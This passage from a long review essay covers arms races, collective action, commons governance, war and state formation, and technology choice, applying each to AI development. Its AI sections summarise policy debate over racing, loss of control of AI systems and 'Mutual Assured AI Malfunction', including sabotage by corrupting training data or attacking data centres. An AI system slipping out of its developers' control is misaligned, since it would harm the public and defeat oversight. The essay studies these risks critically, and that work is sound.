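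Charles Glaser, who defended Jervis in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), replied that states don't know each other's motives. Two peaceful states may still compete because neither can be sure that the other is peaceful, and a little doubt can be enough. A state with the same payoffs as the lender that risked bankruptcy would arm even against a neighbour it thought 90% likely to be peaceful.

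Glaser's reply saves the mechanism, but it doesn't show how many real arms races began this way. Frightened states and greedy ones often buy the same weapons. Jervis similarly argues that Germany's leaders in 1914 thought war was the best way both to expand and to keep what they had. Alexander Wendt makes a more basic objection, that states without a common ruler fear each other only if they have learned to behave as enemies.

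### The AI race as an arms race

Researchers were applying this reasoning to AI by the 2010s, in formal models such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's and in work on offence and defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the balance between attackers and defenders can change as both sides invest more. For instance, better tools for finding software flaws might help attackers at first, then defenders once they had found and fixed most of the flaws.

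Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turned the comparison with arms races into a proposal for governments. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They start from a world with no central authority, in which states seek strength because they cannot count on help. This closely resembles Herz's argument. They also cite the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and model their proposal on mutual assured destruction.

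They describe AI as close to Jervis's first world. It might give one state a decisive offensive advantage, for example by locating the submarines that rivals rely on for nuclear retaliation. Defensive AI projects would also be hard to tell from offensive ones, because the same chips can run a system that designs medicines or one that attacks power grids. But nobody has yet demonstrated a decisive advantage, and much of the pressure to race depends on governments believing in it.

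The AI race might also have a finishing line, which Smith notes ordinary arms races lack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first state to fully automate AI research could gain a lead that lasts for years or indefinitely. If so, a state that fell behind could not catch up later by spending more, whereas countries in Richardson's model can. But if rivals could soon copy the leader's work, being second would be much less dangerous, and a state could wait without much risk.

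AI also differs from battleships in that a state might lose control of its own system. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of this to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But officials who believed in the danger would have less to gain from racing alone, which is why *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as an assurance game.

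Rivals can see a very large data centre from space, but not the purpose of the work inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly for this reason. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would carry on in secret.

Their alternative is deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that suspected a rival of seeking a monopoly on power through AI would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders to corrupt the training data, attack the data centre's power and cooling systems with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Since any state that tried to win the race could expect this response, none would have much to gain by trying. They don't think a state could avoid sabotage by building underground, because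 construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this position but need to maintain it. They recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate and place data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify the data centres, on the model of the ABM Treaty.

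*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but objects that sabotage may stop working. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other interference, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI may improve gradually, with no obvious moment at which a project becomes intolerable.

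The historical cases in *Superintelligence Strategy* give its proposal little support. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but did not end the country's nuclear programme. A government might reasonably gamble that its rival would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centre, or that an attack would only delay the work.

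MAIM also needs much of the information whose absence supposedly makes a treaty unenforceable. If spies can learn enough about a project to sabotage it in time, they can probably also catch many violations of an agreement to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that an agreement needs the threat of force behind it, but that threat could help enforce a treaty instead of replacing one. The United States and China, which agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, would still have to decide which projects to forbid and how much of their own research to show each other.

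## The commons: Olson, Hardin and Ostrom's rebuttal, 1965 to the present

The mill workers who gave time and money to the ten-hours campaign also won a shorter day for workmates who had given nothing. The American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group will free ride, even on something they all want, unless someone compels them to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. His argument gives reason to expect most campaigns of this kind to fail.

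Olson compared such groups to firms in a competitive market. Thousands of wheat farmers might all earn more if they all grew less, because the price would rise. But a farmer who cuts only his own crop has less to sell at practically the same price. The farmers could ask the government to support the price, but a farmer who contributes nothing to the lobbying gets the same price as one who contributes. Rivals who want a law to restrain them all, as the Staffordshire potters did, still need somebody to bear the cost of getting it passed.

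Suppose a tariff would be worth £1 million to an industry and the campaign for it would cost £300,000. A firm with half the sales gains £500,000, so it will pay for the whole campaign if it has to. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, since the other firms benefit without paying. If four equal firms share the gain, each gets £250,000. None will pay alone, but any two would profit from splitting the cost, and each would notice if another dropped out. They may or may not reach an agreement. If a thousand equal firms share the gain, each gets £1,000. More than 300 would have to join before their combined gain exceeded the cost. Nobody would notice one missing contribution, and organising so many firms would add to the cost.

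Olson thought that large groups therefore needed "selective incentives", which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. A union may make membership compulsory, and a farmers' association may offer its members cheap insurance. He pointed out that even governments can't pay for basic services by appealing to patriotism, so they levy taxes. He used the same reasoning against Marx's theory of class, arguing that a worker who would gain from a revolution does better still if others take the risks.

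The 26 potteries fit this theory better than the mill workers do. Olson allowed that altruistic people might act for a large group, but thought this rarely mattered in practice. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell replied in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute. If a campaign costs the same however many people benefit, a few enthusiasts can fund it for everyone, and a large group is more likely to include them.

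### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin, is mainly about population growth, but it is best known for its example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets everything it sells for, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit", and together they ruin the pasture. The Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd had asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted", as Econlib recounts.

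Suppose five herders share a pasture and each animal is worth 60 minus the total number grazed, because crowded animals are thinner. A herder with x animals, when the others have y between them, earns x(60 − x − y). He earns most when x is half of 60 − y. If the other four keep 10 animals each, his best choice is also 10. The same is true for each of them, so all five keep 10. But as a group they would earn most with 30 animals, or 6 each.

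| What the herders do | Total animals | Value of each | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone and keeps 10 | 50 | 10 | 100 each |
| All agree to keep 6 | 30 | 30 | 180 each |
| One breaks the agreement and keeps 18 | 42 | 18 | 324 for him, 108 for each of the others |

A herder who adds a seventh animal to his agreed six gains 23, because the new animal is worth 29 and his other six lose 1 each. The other herders' 24 animals also lose 1 each, so the group loses 1 overall. The problem gets worse with more herders, as Olson would have expected. When everyone acts alone, two herders earn 800 between them, five earn 500 and 59 earn just 59, though the same pasture could yield 900 in every case.

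The five herders nevertheless stop at 50 animals and earn something. They would earn nothing only if newcomers kept arriving until there were 60. The ruin Hardin predicted therefore depends on his assumption that the pasture is open to all. He saw private property as one way to close it. For air and water, which are hard to fence, he recommended laws and taxes, or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

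### Ostrom's reply

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, objected that Hardin had described open access, not a commons. Historically, a commons usually belonged to a known group who could exclude outsiders and make rules for one another. Hardin accepted much of this in 1994, when he wrote about the tragedy of the "unmanaged" commons. The distinction mattered for policy. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) recounts that many scholars before the 1980s presumed that users could not organise themselves, and so recommended private or government ownership.

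Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes several communities that managed a shared resource for centuries. One is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families owned their grain fields and hay meadows privately but shared the summer pastures higher up. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to regulate the pastures and barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using them. A 1517 rule forbade anyone to send up more cows than he could feed through the winter, so a family's hay supply limited how many cows it could graze there.

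The villagers counted the cows each summer, partly because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many it sent to the pastures. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many, and he kept half the fine, which gave him a reason to check. The villagers voted on the rules themselves. Families owed work on the roads and huts in proportion to the cattle they sent. The pastures were still productive when Netting studied them in the 1970s.

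Ostrom compared cases like this with others in which users had failed, and proposed eight "design principles" that the lasting institutions shared:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
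5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

Törbel's fines show that Ostrom did not do without coercion. She disagreed with many of Hardin's readers about who could exercise it.

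### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with groups of eight students, who invested tokens over many rounds. A token in the private account always paid 5 cents. A token in the shared account paid more at first, but its return fell as the group invested more, just as each animal on a shared pasture is worth less as the herd grows. The group would gain most by putting 36 tokens into the shared account. Purely self-interested players would be expected to put in 64 and get about 40% of the possible gain.

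The results below are for groups in which each player had 25 tokens a round.

| What players could do | Share of the possible gain | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | 21% | |
| Pay to fine one another | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters had introduced | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines that the group had chosen to adopt | 93% | 90% |

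When the students could neither talk nor fine each other, they did even worse than the theory predicted. When they could only fine each other, they spent so much on fines that they ended up with less than they would have without them. Talking helped a great deal, even though promises weren't binding. The groups that chose to adopt fines did best, and their members broke agreements only 4% of the time, compared with 42% in groups that declined them. The groups that declined earned 56% of the maximum possible return. Only a handful of groups faced this choice, and the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to adopt fines.

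Later work gives clearer support for the value of talking than for the value of fining. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work calls it a major finding that many people will pay to punish free riders. But in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016), Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan found that communication increased cooperation in a similar game, while such punishment did not, whether or not players could talk.

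The field evidence covers far more people. Cox and colleagues examined 91 studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and rated each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the design principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. They also coded 77 cases by whether each principle was present and whether the community managed its resource successfully. Each principle had at least twice as many cases supporting it as contradicting it. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means that much of the criticism did not come from fieldwork.

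All three reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom taught. To guard against bias, they had two people rate every study and used the lower score when the two disagreed. Missing data is a harder problem, since many cases had no information on some of the principles. The review also can't show whether the principles or cooperation came first, because a village that already gets on well may find it easier to appoint monitors and settle disputes.

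### Can the rebuttal work for the whole world?

Like the lenders, the herders can keep an agreement if they expect to meet again. Suppose that when one of them breaks it, the others notice at the end of the year and all five go back to 10 animals each for good. The cheat gains 144 in the first year and loses 80 in every later year, so he does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of another year is above about 64%. If the others take two years to notice, that chance has to be above about 80%.

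A fine can also protect the agreement. A fine of 24 for each extra animal is enough if the herders always catch offenders, but it has to be 96 if they catch them only one time in four. The herders must also know who is entitled to graze and who owns which animals. Ostrom favoured small first penalties because people sometimes break rules by mistake or in a bad year, and a modest fine reassures the others without driving the offender out.

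In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues doubted that these lessons would transfer easily to the whole world. Global agreements involve more participants with less in common, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. With only one planet to experiment on, people also can't learn from failures elsewhere, as villages can.

The Montreal Protocol shows that global restraint is possible. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later agreed to eliminate them. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. Monitoring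 also helped to enforce the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

But protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than most. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett stressed an official American estimate that the cuts would benefit the United States far more than they cost, even if no other country joined. The United States was like Olson's large firm, which will pay for the whole campaign if others won't contribute.

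Only a handful of countries hunted whales in the Antarctic after the Second World War, but they still failed to conserve them. The International Whaling Commission set a single annual quota for all the fleets, so each fleet raced to kill as many whales as it could before the quota ran out. A country could exempt itself from a rule by objecting to it, and no international observers sailed with the fleets until 1972. Soviet whalers killed about 180,000 more whales worldwide than they reported. By the early 1970s only a few hundred Antarctic blue whales remained, down from perhaps 240,000 before industrial whaling began.

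The whalers may not all have wanted restraint. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner might profit from hunting a slow-breeding species to extinction, if money in the bank grows faster than its population does. If that was true of the whales, each fleet was doing what a monopolist would have done, and better monitoring would have saved the whales only if someone other than the whalers had set the limits.

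### AI safety as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, applied the theory of collective action to AI companies in 2019. They argued that buyers will find it hard to judge how safe a complex system is, and that many of the people it harms may not be customers. A company that pays for extra testing therefore gets only part of the benefit. Rivals could keep cutting back on testing until winning the race was barely worth it.

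Their argument has a documented connection with Olson's through Thomas Schelling. Their definition of a collective action problem originally came from Schelling, and Olson named him in his preface as the critic who helped him most.

They list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is greater confidence that the others will keep the agreement. The other four are changes in payoffs, shown here with the herders' figures: a higher reward when everyone keeps the agreement (180), a smaller loss for those who keep it when someone else cheats (108), a smaller gain from cheating (324), and a worse result when everyone cheats (100). A shared fear of disaster would encourage cooperation by making the result of everyone cheating look worse.

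Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about risks and rivals, joint research on safety, more outside oversight, and rewards for companies that meet high standards. They stress that companies could cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. They cite a 2018 commitment by OpenAI as an example of a promise meant to prevent a harmful race. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI itself would decide which projects qualified, so no outside party could enforce the commitment.

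AI developers meet some of Ostrom's conditions. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and they know one another and deal with each other repeatedly. The Antarctic fleets show, however, that a small number of participants is not enough. Monitoring is also much harder than in Törbel, where anyone could count cows. Askell and colleagues concede that even experts may struggle to measure a system's safety, and that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is honouring an agreement.

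Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models how developers might come to follow or ignore ethical guidelines. In the model, cooperation is most likely when groups are small, cooperating requires little sacrifice, and the perceived risk of failure is high. This suggests starting with a few undemanding commitments among the leading companies, though the demanding ones may matter most.

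In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield warned that competition law might treat some cooperation on safety between AI companies as collusion. If so, the companies lack the right to organise that Ostrom's seventh principle requires. A government would then have to grant that right and make sure the companies did not use it to raise prices or keep out new competitors.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a system closer to the Montreal Protocol in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries that regulated AI adequately. Members would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and would restrict exports to those countries of the specialised chips that AI requires. This could make staying outside expensive, as the trade restrictions on CFCs did. But the proposal leaves out military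 AI, where a state may value an advantage over its rivals more than the trade it would lose.

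## War, state formation and selection among states, 1975 to 2024

Governments will sacrifice trade for military strength if they believe their survival depends on it. The American sociologist Charles Tilly thought survival did depend on military strength for most of European history. Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and "twenty-something" four centuries later, according to Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011), a short essay on a book Tilly edited in 1975. Tilly thought the survivors had built much of the modern state in the course of paying for their wars.

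### How war built the tax office

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, describes how war led rulers to build states. A lord who wants to hold off his rivals needs soldiers, weapons and food. Plunder may pay for one campaign, but a permanent army needs a regular income, so he borrows from merchants and taxes his subjects. To collect the taxes he hires accountants and police, who keep their posts after the war and make the next one easier to finance. They also strengthen him against nobles at home who have their own armies. In the 1620s, for example, Louis XIII of France, advised by Cardinal Richelieu, began destroying the castles of rebel lords.

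Subjects resisted these demands. Tilly argues that where they resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Before the twentieth century, a state that put too little effort into war was "likely to disappear".

French royal debt illustrates the cost of war. After losing Milan in 1522, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5% interest. By 1595 the national debt was 300 million francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes rose during wars and seldom returned to their old level.

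The size of the state depended on how hard it was to raise money for war. Brandenburg-Prussia had few people and wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbours, so it built an enormous bureaucracy. England could tax trade as it passed through the ports, which took far fewer officials than taxing land.

Tilly compares governments to gangsters who charge shopkeepers for protection from dangers that the gangsters create. In an example he takes from the historian Frederic Lane, a prince spends 50 on keeping order and holding off enemies, collects 75 in taxes and keeps the other 25. Such a prince may be happy with military competition. The competitive-compulsion argument assumes that all the rivals would prefer restraint, but in Tilly's account the taxpayers are more likely to prefer it than the kings.

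Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and other scholars have found gaps in it. *War, Trade, and State Formation* (Spruyt 2007) points out that Norman and French kings had effective administrations by the thirteenth century, before the great changes in warfare. Spruyt also thinks Tilly fails to explain why people turned to kings for protection when other lords could have offered it.

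*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivals cause heavier taxation. Rulers also have rivals at home, so they have reason to collect as much as they can even when no neighbour threatens them. In its analysis, foreign competition produces larger and more centralised states only where states are crowded together and value their independence. Where states are far apart, competition produces larger but looser empires.

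### Copying the winners

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued more generally in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states more alike when no authority stands above them. States that look after themselves badly lose ground, and the rest copy those that do well. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, for example, other powers copied its general staff and its system of conscription. Waltz called a related process socialization, as when the Bolsheviks, who at first scorned ordinary diplomacy, began practising it within a few years.

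Waltz thought that states seldom disappear. He asked whether countries such as France, Egypt and Uganda were more likely than companies such as Ford and IBM to exist in a hundred years, and said he would bet on the countries, "perhaps even on Uganda". His list of countries also included the Soviet Union, which dissolved twelve years later. If he was right that states seldom disappear, competition between them has to work mostly through imitation and fear.

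There is some evidence that competition leads states to adopt new technology. *Technological Change and the International System* examined how states adopted technology over two hundred years. They adopted it faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and governments' policies to promote adoption were related to their worries about rising competition. The paper's explanation is that leaders want to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, which is anticipation in the sense used here. But some military imitation looks more like fashion. In the late nineteenth century, Chile's army adopted Prussian uniforms along with Prussian training, including spiked helmets that probably did little for the country's defence.

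### Why kings outlasted city leagues

In the later Middle Ages, Europe had other forms of political organisation besides territorial kingdoms, including leagues of towns such as the Hansa, which linked trading cities around the Baltic and the North Sea. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that territorial states had a competitive advantage over such alternatives. Kings could standardise weights and measures across their lands, and these reforms went together with a greater capacity to wage war. Merchants often wanted the same reforms, along with uniform coinage and written laws, so trade as well as war could favour a king.

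The leagues also had the free-rider problem that Olson described. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, explains that the Hansa relied on voluntary payments from its members and could do little more than expel those that refused. When it went to war with Denmark in 1360, it could not make all its cities take part. The Swabian league of southern German towns raised more than 12,000 infantry in 1385, but some forty commissioners from the towns had to approve its manoeuvres. In 1388 it lost a battle at Döffingen to a smaller army of lords.

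These failures explain why a league might lose to a king, but they don't show that kings generally eliminated their smaller rivals. Abramson collected data on all European states from 1100 to 1790, counting any territory that could levy taxes, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation. The average state more than doubled in area between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, as theories of selection by war would predict. But a few very large states account for that increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to roughly 300 in 1790.

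Small states were also more likely to survive. Abramson found that, among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile for size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The relationship hardly changed as cannon, new fortifications and larger armies transformed warfare.

His explanation is that rich towns could hire soldiers. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60% more revenue than France. To test whether towns caused political fragmentation, he divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and used past temperature changes, which made some places better for growing wheat and so for feeding a town. Doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

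This is strong evidence that war did not select for size before the French Revolution. It is weaker evidence against Tilly's claim about money, since a small state that bought a good army met the condition he described. Some of the turnover was also unrelated to war. Bavaria and the Palatinate, for example, united in 1777 because Bavaria's ruling line had died out.

Selection against small states became far more severe soon after Abramson's data end. In 1803, under French pressure, larger German states absorbed nearly all the territories ruled by bishops and abbots and all but six of the free cities. Many small states had survived for centuries inside the Holy Roman Empire, whose laws and rivalries made them difficult to conquer. They disappeared within a few years when that order broke down.

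### When conquest became rare

In *State Death* (2007), the American political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the states that have existed since 1816. She counted a state as dead when it lost control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of roughly 200 states died, and about three-quarters of those deaths were violent. States lying between two rivals, as Poland did, were in particular danger, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A government can reform its army or tax system but can't change its country's location. To the extent that location decided which states died, conquest did not select for good government or an efficient army.

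Conquest has very rarely destroyed a state since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an international coalition restored Kuwait's independence seven months later. Fazal attributes the decline in conquest largely to a norm against it that the United States supported. Nuclear weapons may also have contributed, and the norm did not deter Russia from trying to seize Kyiv in 2022. Still, badly run states have mostly kept their independence for eighty years, which they could not have done if military competition were always as severe as in the Europe Tilly describes.

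In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the view that European expansion overseas was a case of selection, in which centuries of fighting one another made Europeans strong enough to rule much of the world. He argues that this view projects the conditions of the nineteenth century onto earlier ones. From 1500 to about 1750, Europeans in Asia and Africa usually came in small numbers, without the large armies that had supposedly made them superior. They held ports and sea routes, relied on local allies and generally deferred to powerful rulers on land. In 1662 the Dutch surrendered their main fort on Taiwan to the Chinese commander Koxinga. The English East India Company fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, lost and had to ask for pardon.

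Sharman also doubts that rulers can easily learn from war, because so many things affect who wins. Rulers may copy a victor's most visible habits and miss the ones that mattered. This is a problem for Waltz's argument in particular, because it depends mostly on imitation when few states die.

### Cavalry and large states

Peter Turchin, who studied animal populations before he turned to history, thinks war has selected strongly for large societies over thousands of years. His group simulates wars between imaginary communities and compares the results with the historical record.

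*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a model that shows how such simulations work. Each year the chief community of a polity decides whether to attack its weakest neighbour. If the attacker has power F and the neighbour has power G, the attacker wins with probability Fᵃ/(Fᵃ + Gᵃ), where a determines how much an advantage in power matters. When a is 2, an attacker twice as powerful as its neighbour wins 80% of the time. Losses from fighting make attacks less likely. Subordinate communities can rebel, taking their own subordinates with them, so polities grow and break apart in cycles like those of early states.

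In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Turchin and three colleagues simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the model, horse-based military technology spread outward from the steppe. Communities could acquire institutions that held large populations together, but these were hard to maintain and tended to decay unless war favoured the groups that had them. The simulation accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states appeared historically. The fit is impressive, but the researchers had built the steppe and the spread of cavalry into the model, and another cause that followed the same geography could produce a similar map.

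*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), by Turchin and a larger team, used historical records instead of a simulation. It compared 17 possible causes across 373 past societies in a database called Seshat. Agriculture and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, best predicted later increases in the size and complexity of societies. The records are sparse for early periods. In 2021 several of the same researchers retracted a paper on religion that used Seshat, after critics objected to how they had treated missing evidence.

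Turchin's results and Abramson's can both be right. Cavalry could have favoured large empires near the steppe over many centuries while wealthy towns in western Europe kept defending themselves with hired soldiers. Together, the results count against a general law that larger or more centralised states win. Which kinds of states win depends on the technology, who can pay for it and how long the contest lasts.

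### When a useful technology favours an unequal state

Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic rivalry limits which technologies societies can refuse. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that rivalry also limits how far a state can serve its own people. A technology that makes everyone more productive can therefore leave people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat them badly.

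Suppose two states have equal populations and a new crop raises each person's output from 10 to 14. One state shares the gain widely. The other takes much more for its army, since the crop is easy to store and seize.

| | Produced per person | Taken for the army | Left for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states, before the new crop | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Sharing state, with the new crop | 14 | 2 | 12 |
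| Unequal state, with the new crop | 14 | 6 | 8 |

Without a rival, the people of the sharing state would gain 3 each. But the unequal state spends three times as much on its army, and by the formula above, with a = 2, it would win a war 90% of the time. If it conquers its neighbour and rules both populations the same way, everyone ends up with 8, less than they had before the crop arrived. The sharing state could save itself by also taking 6, but its people would then be no better off than if they had lost.

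The history of farming partly fits this story. A 2022 study of ancient European skeletons and DNA found that early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than expected from their genes, which suggests poor health or nutrition. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found that hierarchies developed where cereals had a large advantage over root crops, and that fertile land alone did not produce them. Cereals ripen together and keep well, so they are easy to tax, whereas many roots can stay in the ground until someone needs them. But people in Mesopotamia farmed for thousands of years before they lived in states, so competition between states can't explain the early decline in health. Crowding, disease and a narrower diet probably explain much of it.

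Russia's victory over Sweden in the Great Northern War (1700–1721) is a better example of an unequal state winning. Peter the Great conscripted serfs for life and introduced a poll tax that tied peasants more closely to their landlords, while most Swedish peasants were free and had their own chamber in parliament. But Russia also had several times as many people as Sweden, so its victory doesn't show that serfdom made it stronger.

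Britain's wars with France, by contrast, suggest that a government that shares power can win if its people then produce more or contribute more willingly. Tilly reports that during the Napoleonic Wars British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income, almost three times the French level. Parliament controlled taxation, and the people it represented were more willing to pay and to lend. But Parliament mainly represented landowners and wealthy merchants, and most of the men who fought in the navy could not vote.

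These cases show that the effect described in *Anarchy as Architect* can happen, but not that it usually does. Much depends on whose help a technology makes valuable. *Why we live in hierarchies* describes a model in which weapons that favour looters, such as mounted raiders, tend to produce monarchies, while weapons that favour producers give republics a better chance.

### Whom the ruler needs

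Later writers on AI could learn from this history that rivalry compelled rulers both to build armies and tax offices that their subjects did not want and to bargain with the people who supplied the money and men. Kulveit and colleagues use Tilly in their 2025 paper because the pressure to bargain might end while the pressure to build armies and tax offices continued. Hendrycks and colleagues think the ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness, so rivalry might push a government to replace the people it used to bargain with.

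Tilly had already seen something similar in countries that received their weapons from the United States or the Soviet Union. European rulers had built their armies through long struggles with their own subjects, and the resulting agreements left them vulnerable to courts, assemblies and the withdrawal of credit. Rulers who got weapons and protection from abroad could do without such agreements. Their armies were much more powerful than any other organisation in the country, which made seizing power very attractive to the officers.

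People are not always treated well when they are needed. The fourteenth-century plague made labour scarce, and Spruyt describes the argument that this strengthened peasants against landowners and weakened feudalism. In much of eastern Europe, however, landowners later responded to the shortage by forbidding peasants to leave.

Rivalry between states can help people move from one to another. The economist Douglass North, whose work Spruyt summarises, argued that a ruler cannot exploit his subjects without limit if a neighbouring state offers them an alternative. When Louis XIV ended toleration for Protestants in 1685, Brandenburg-Prussia invited them to settle, and about 20,000 went. Its ruler wanted their skills and taxes. An economy that ran on AI would weaken this protection against exploitation too, because rulers would have less need for people's skills and taxes.

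Norway is some evidence that a bargain can outlast the need that produced it. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large oil reserves off its coast in 1969. The government has since received a great deal of money that it did not have to raise from ordinary taxpayers, and Norwegians have kept their rights and gained a large public fund. But Norway still depends on its citizens to run the economy and defend the country, so it is only a partial test of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

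## The case against inevitability, and Dafoe's answer, 1984 to 2018

A selection argument explains the spread of a practice by the failure of its rivals. In the 1980s, sociologists and historians of technology began to ask whether those rivals had been worse or whether influential people had preferred something else. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker argued that a new device can take several forms until particular groups settle on one. Their approach became known as the social construction of technology.

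One of their examples is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model had an enormous front wheel with the rider perched above it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and dangerous enough to show off on. Many women and older men saw a machine that could throw them over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". Since the groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, no technical test could settle which design was best. By the late 1890s nearly everyone had accepted the low machine with a diamond frame and a chain to the back wheel, an outcome Pinch and Bijker call "closure".

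John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't much mind vibration, and many people thought the tyre ugly, but opinion changed when riders who used it began to win races. Pinch and Bijker take this as a case of closure by redefining the problem, from vibration to speed. But it also shows the effect of competition. Once people had chosen to hold races and reward speed, racers who kept solid tyres lost.

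*The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), by Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman, argues that the social construction approach needs a fuller account of power and social structure. Some groups have more money and authority than others, and some never get a say in a technology's design.

### The machinist and the tape

David Noble's history of automated machine tools, *Forces of Production* (1984), centres on power. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts, including parts for other machines. A machinist traditionally guided the tool with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways of automating this work.

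General Electric built a "record-playback" system in 1946–47. A machinist made one part while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and playing the tape back produced copies. Under numerical control, a programmer calculated the cutter's path from the drawing and put the instructions on tape, so nobody had to make the part by hand first. According to EBSCO's account, record-playback multiplied the value of a machinist's skill, while numerical control reduced the need for it.

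Noble argued that managers dropped record-playback largely for that reason. General Electric had just been through a major strike, and record-playback left the pace and method of work to the machinists. Numerical control moved those decisions to an office that managers controlled.

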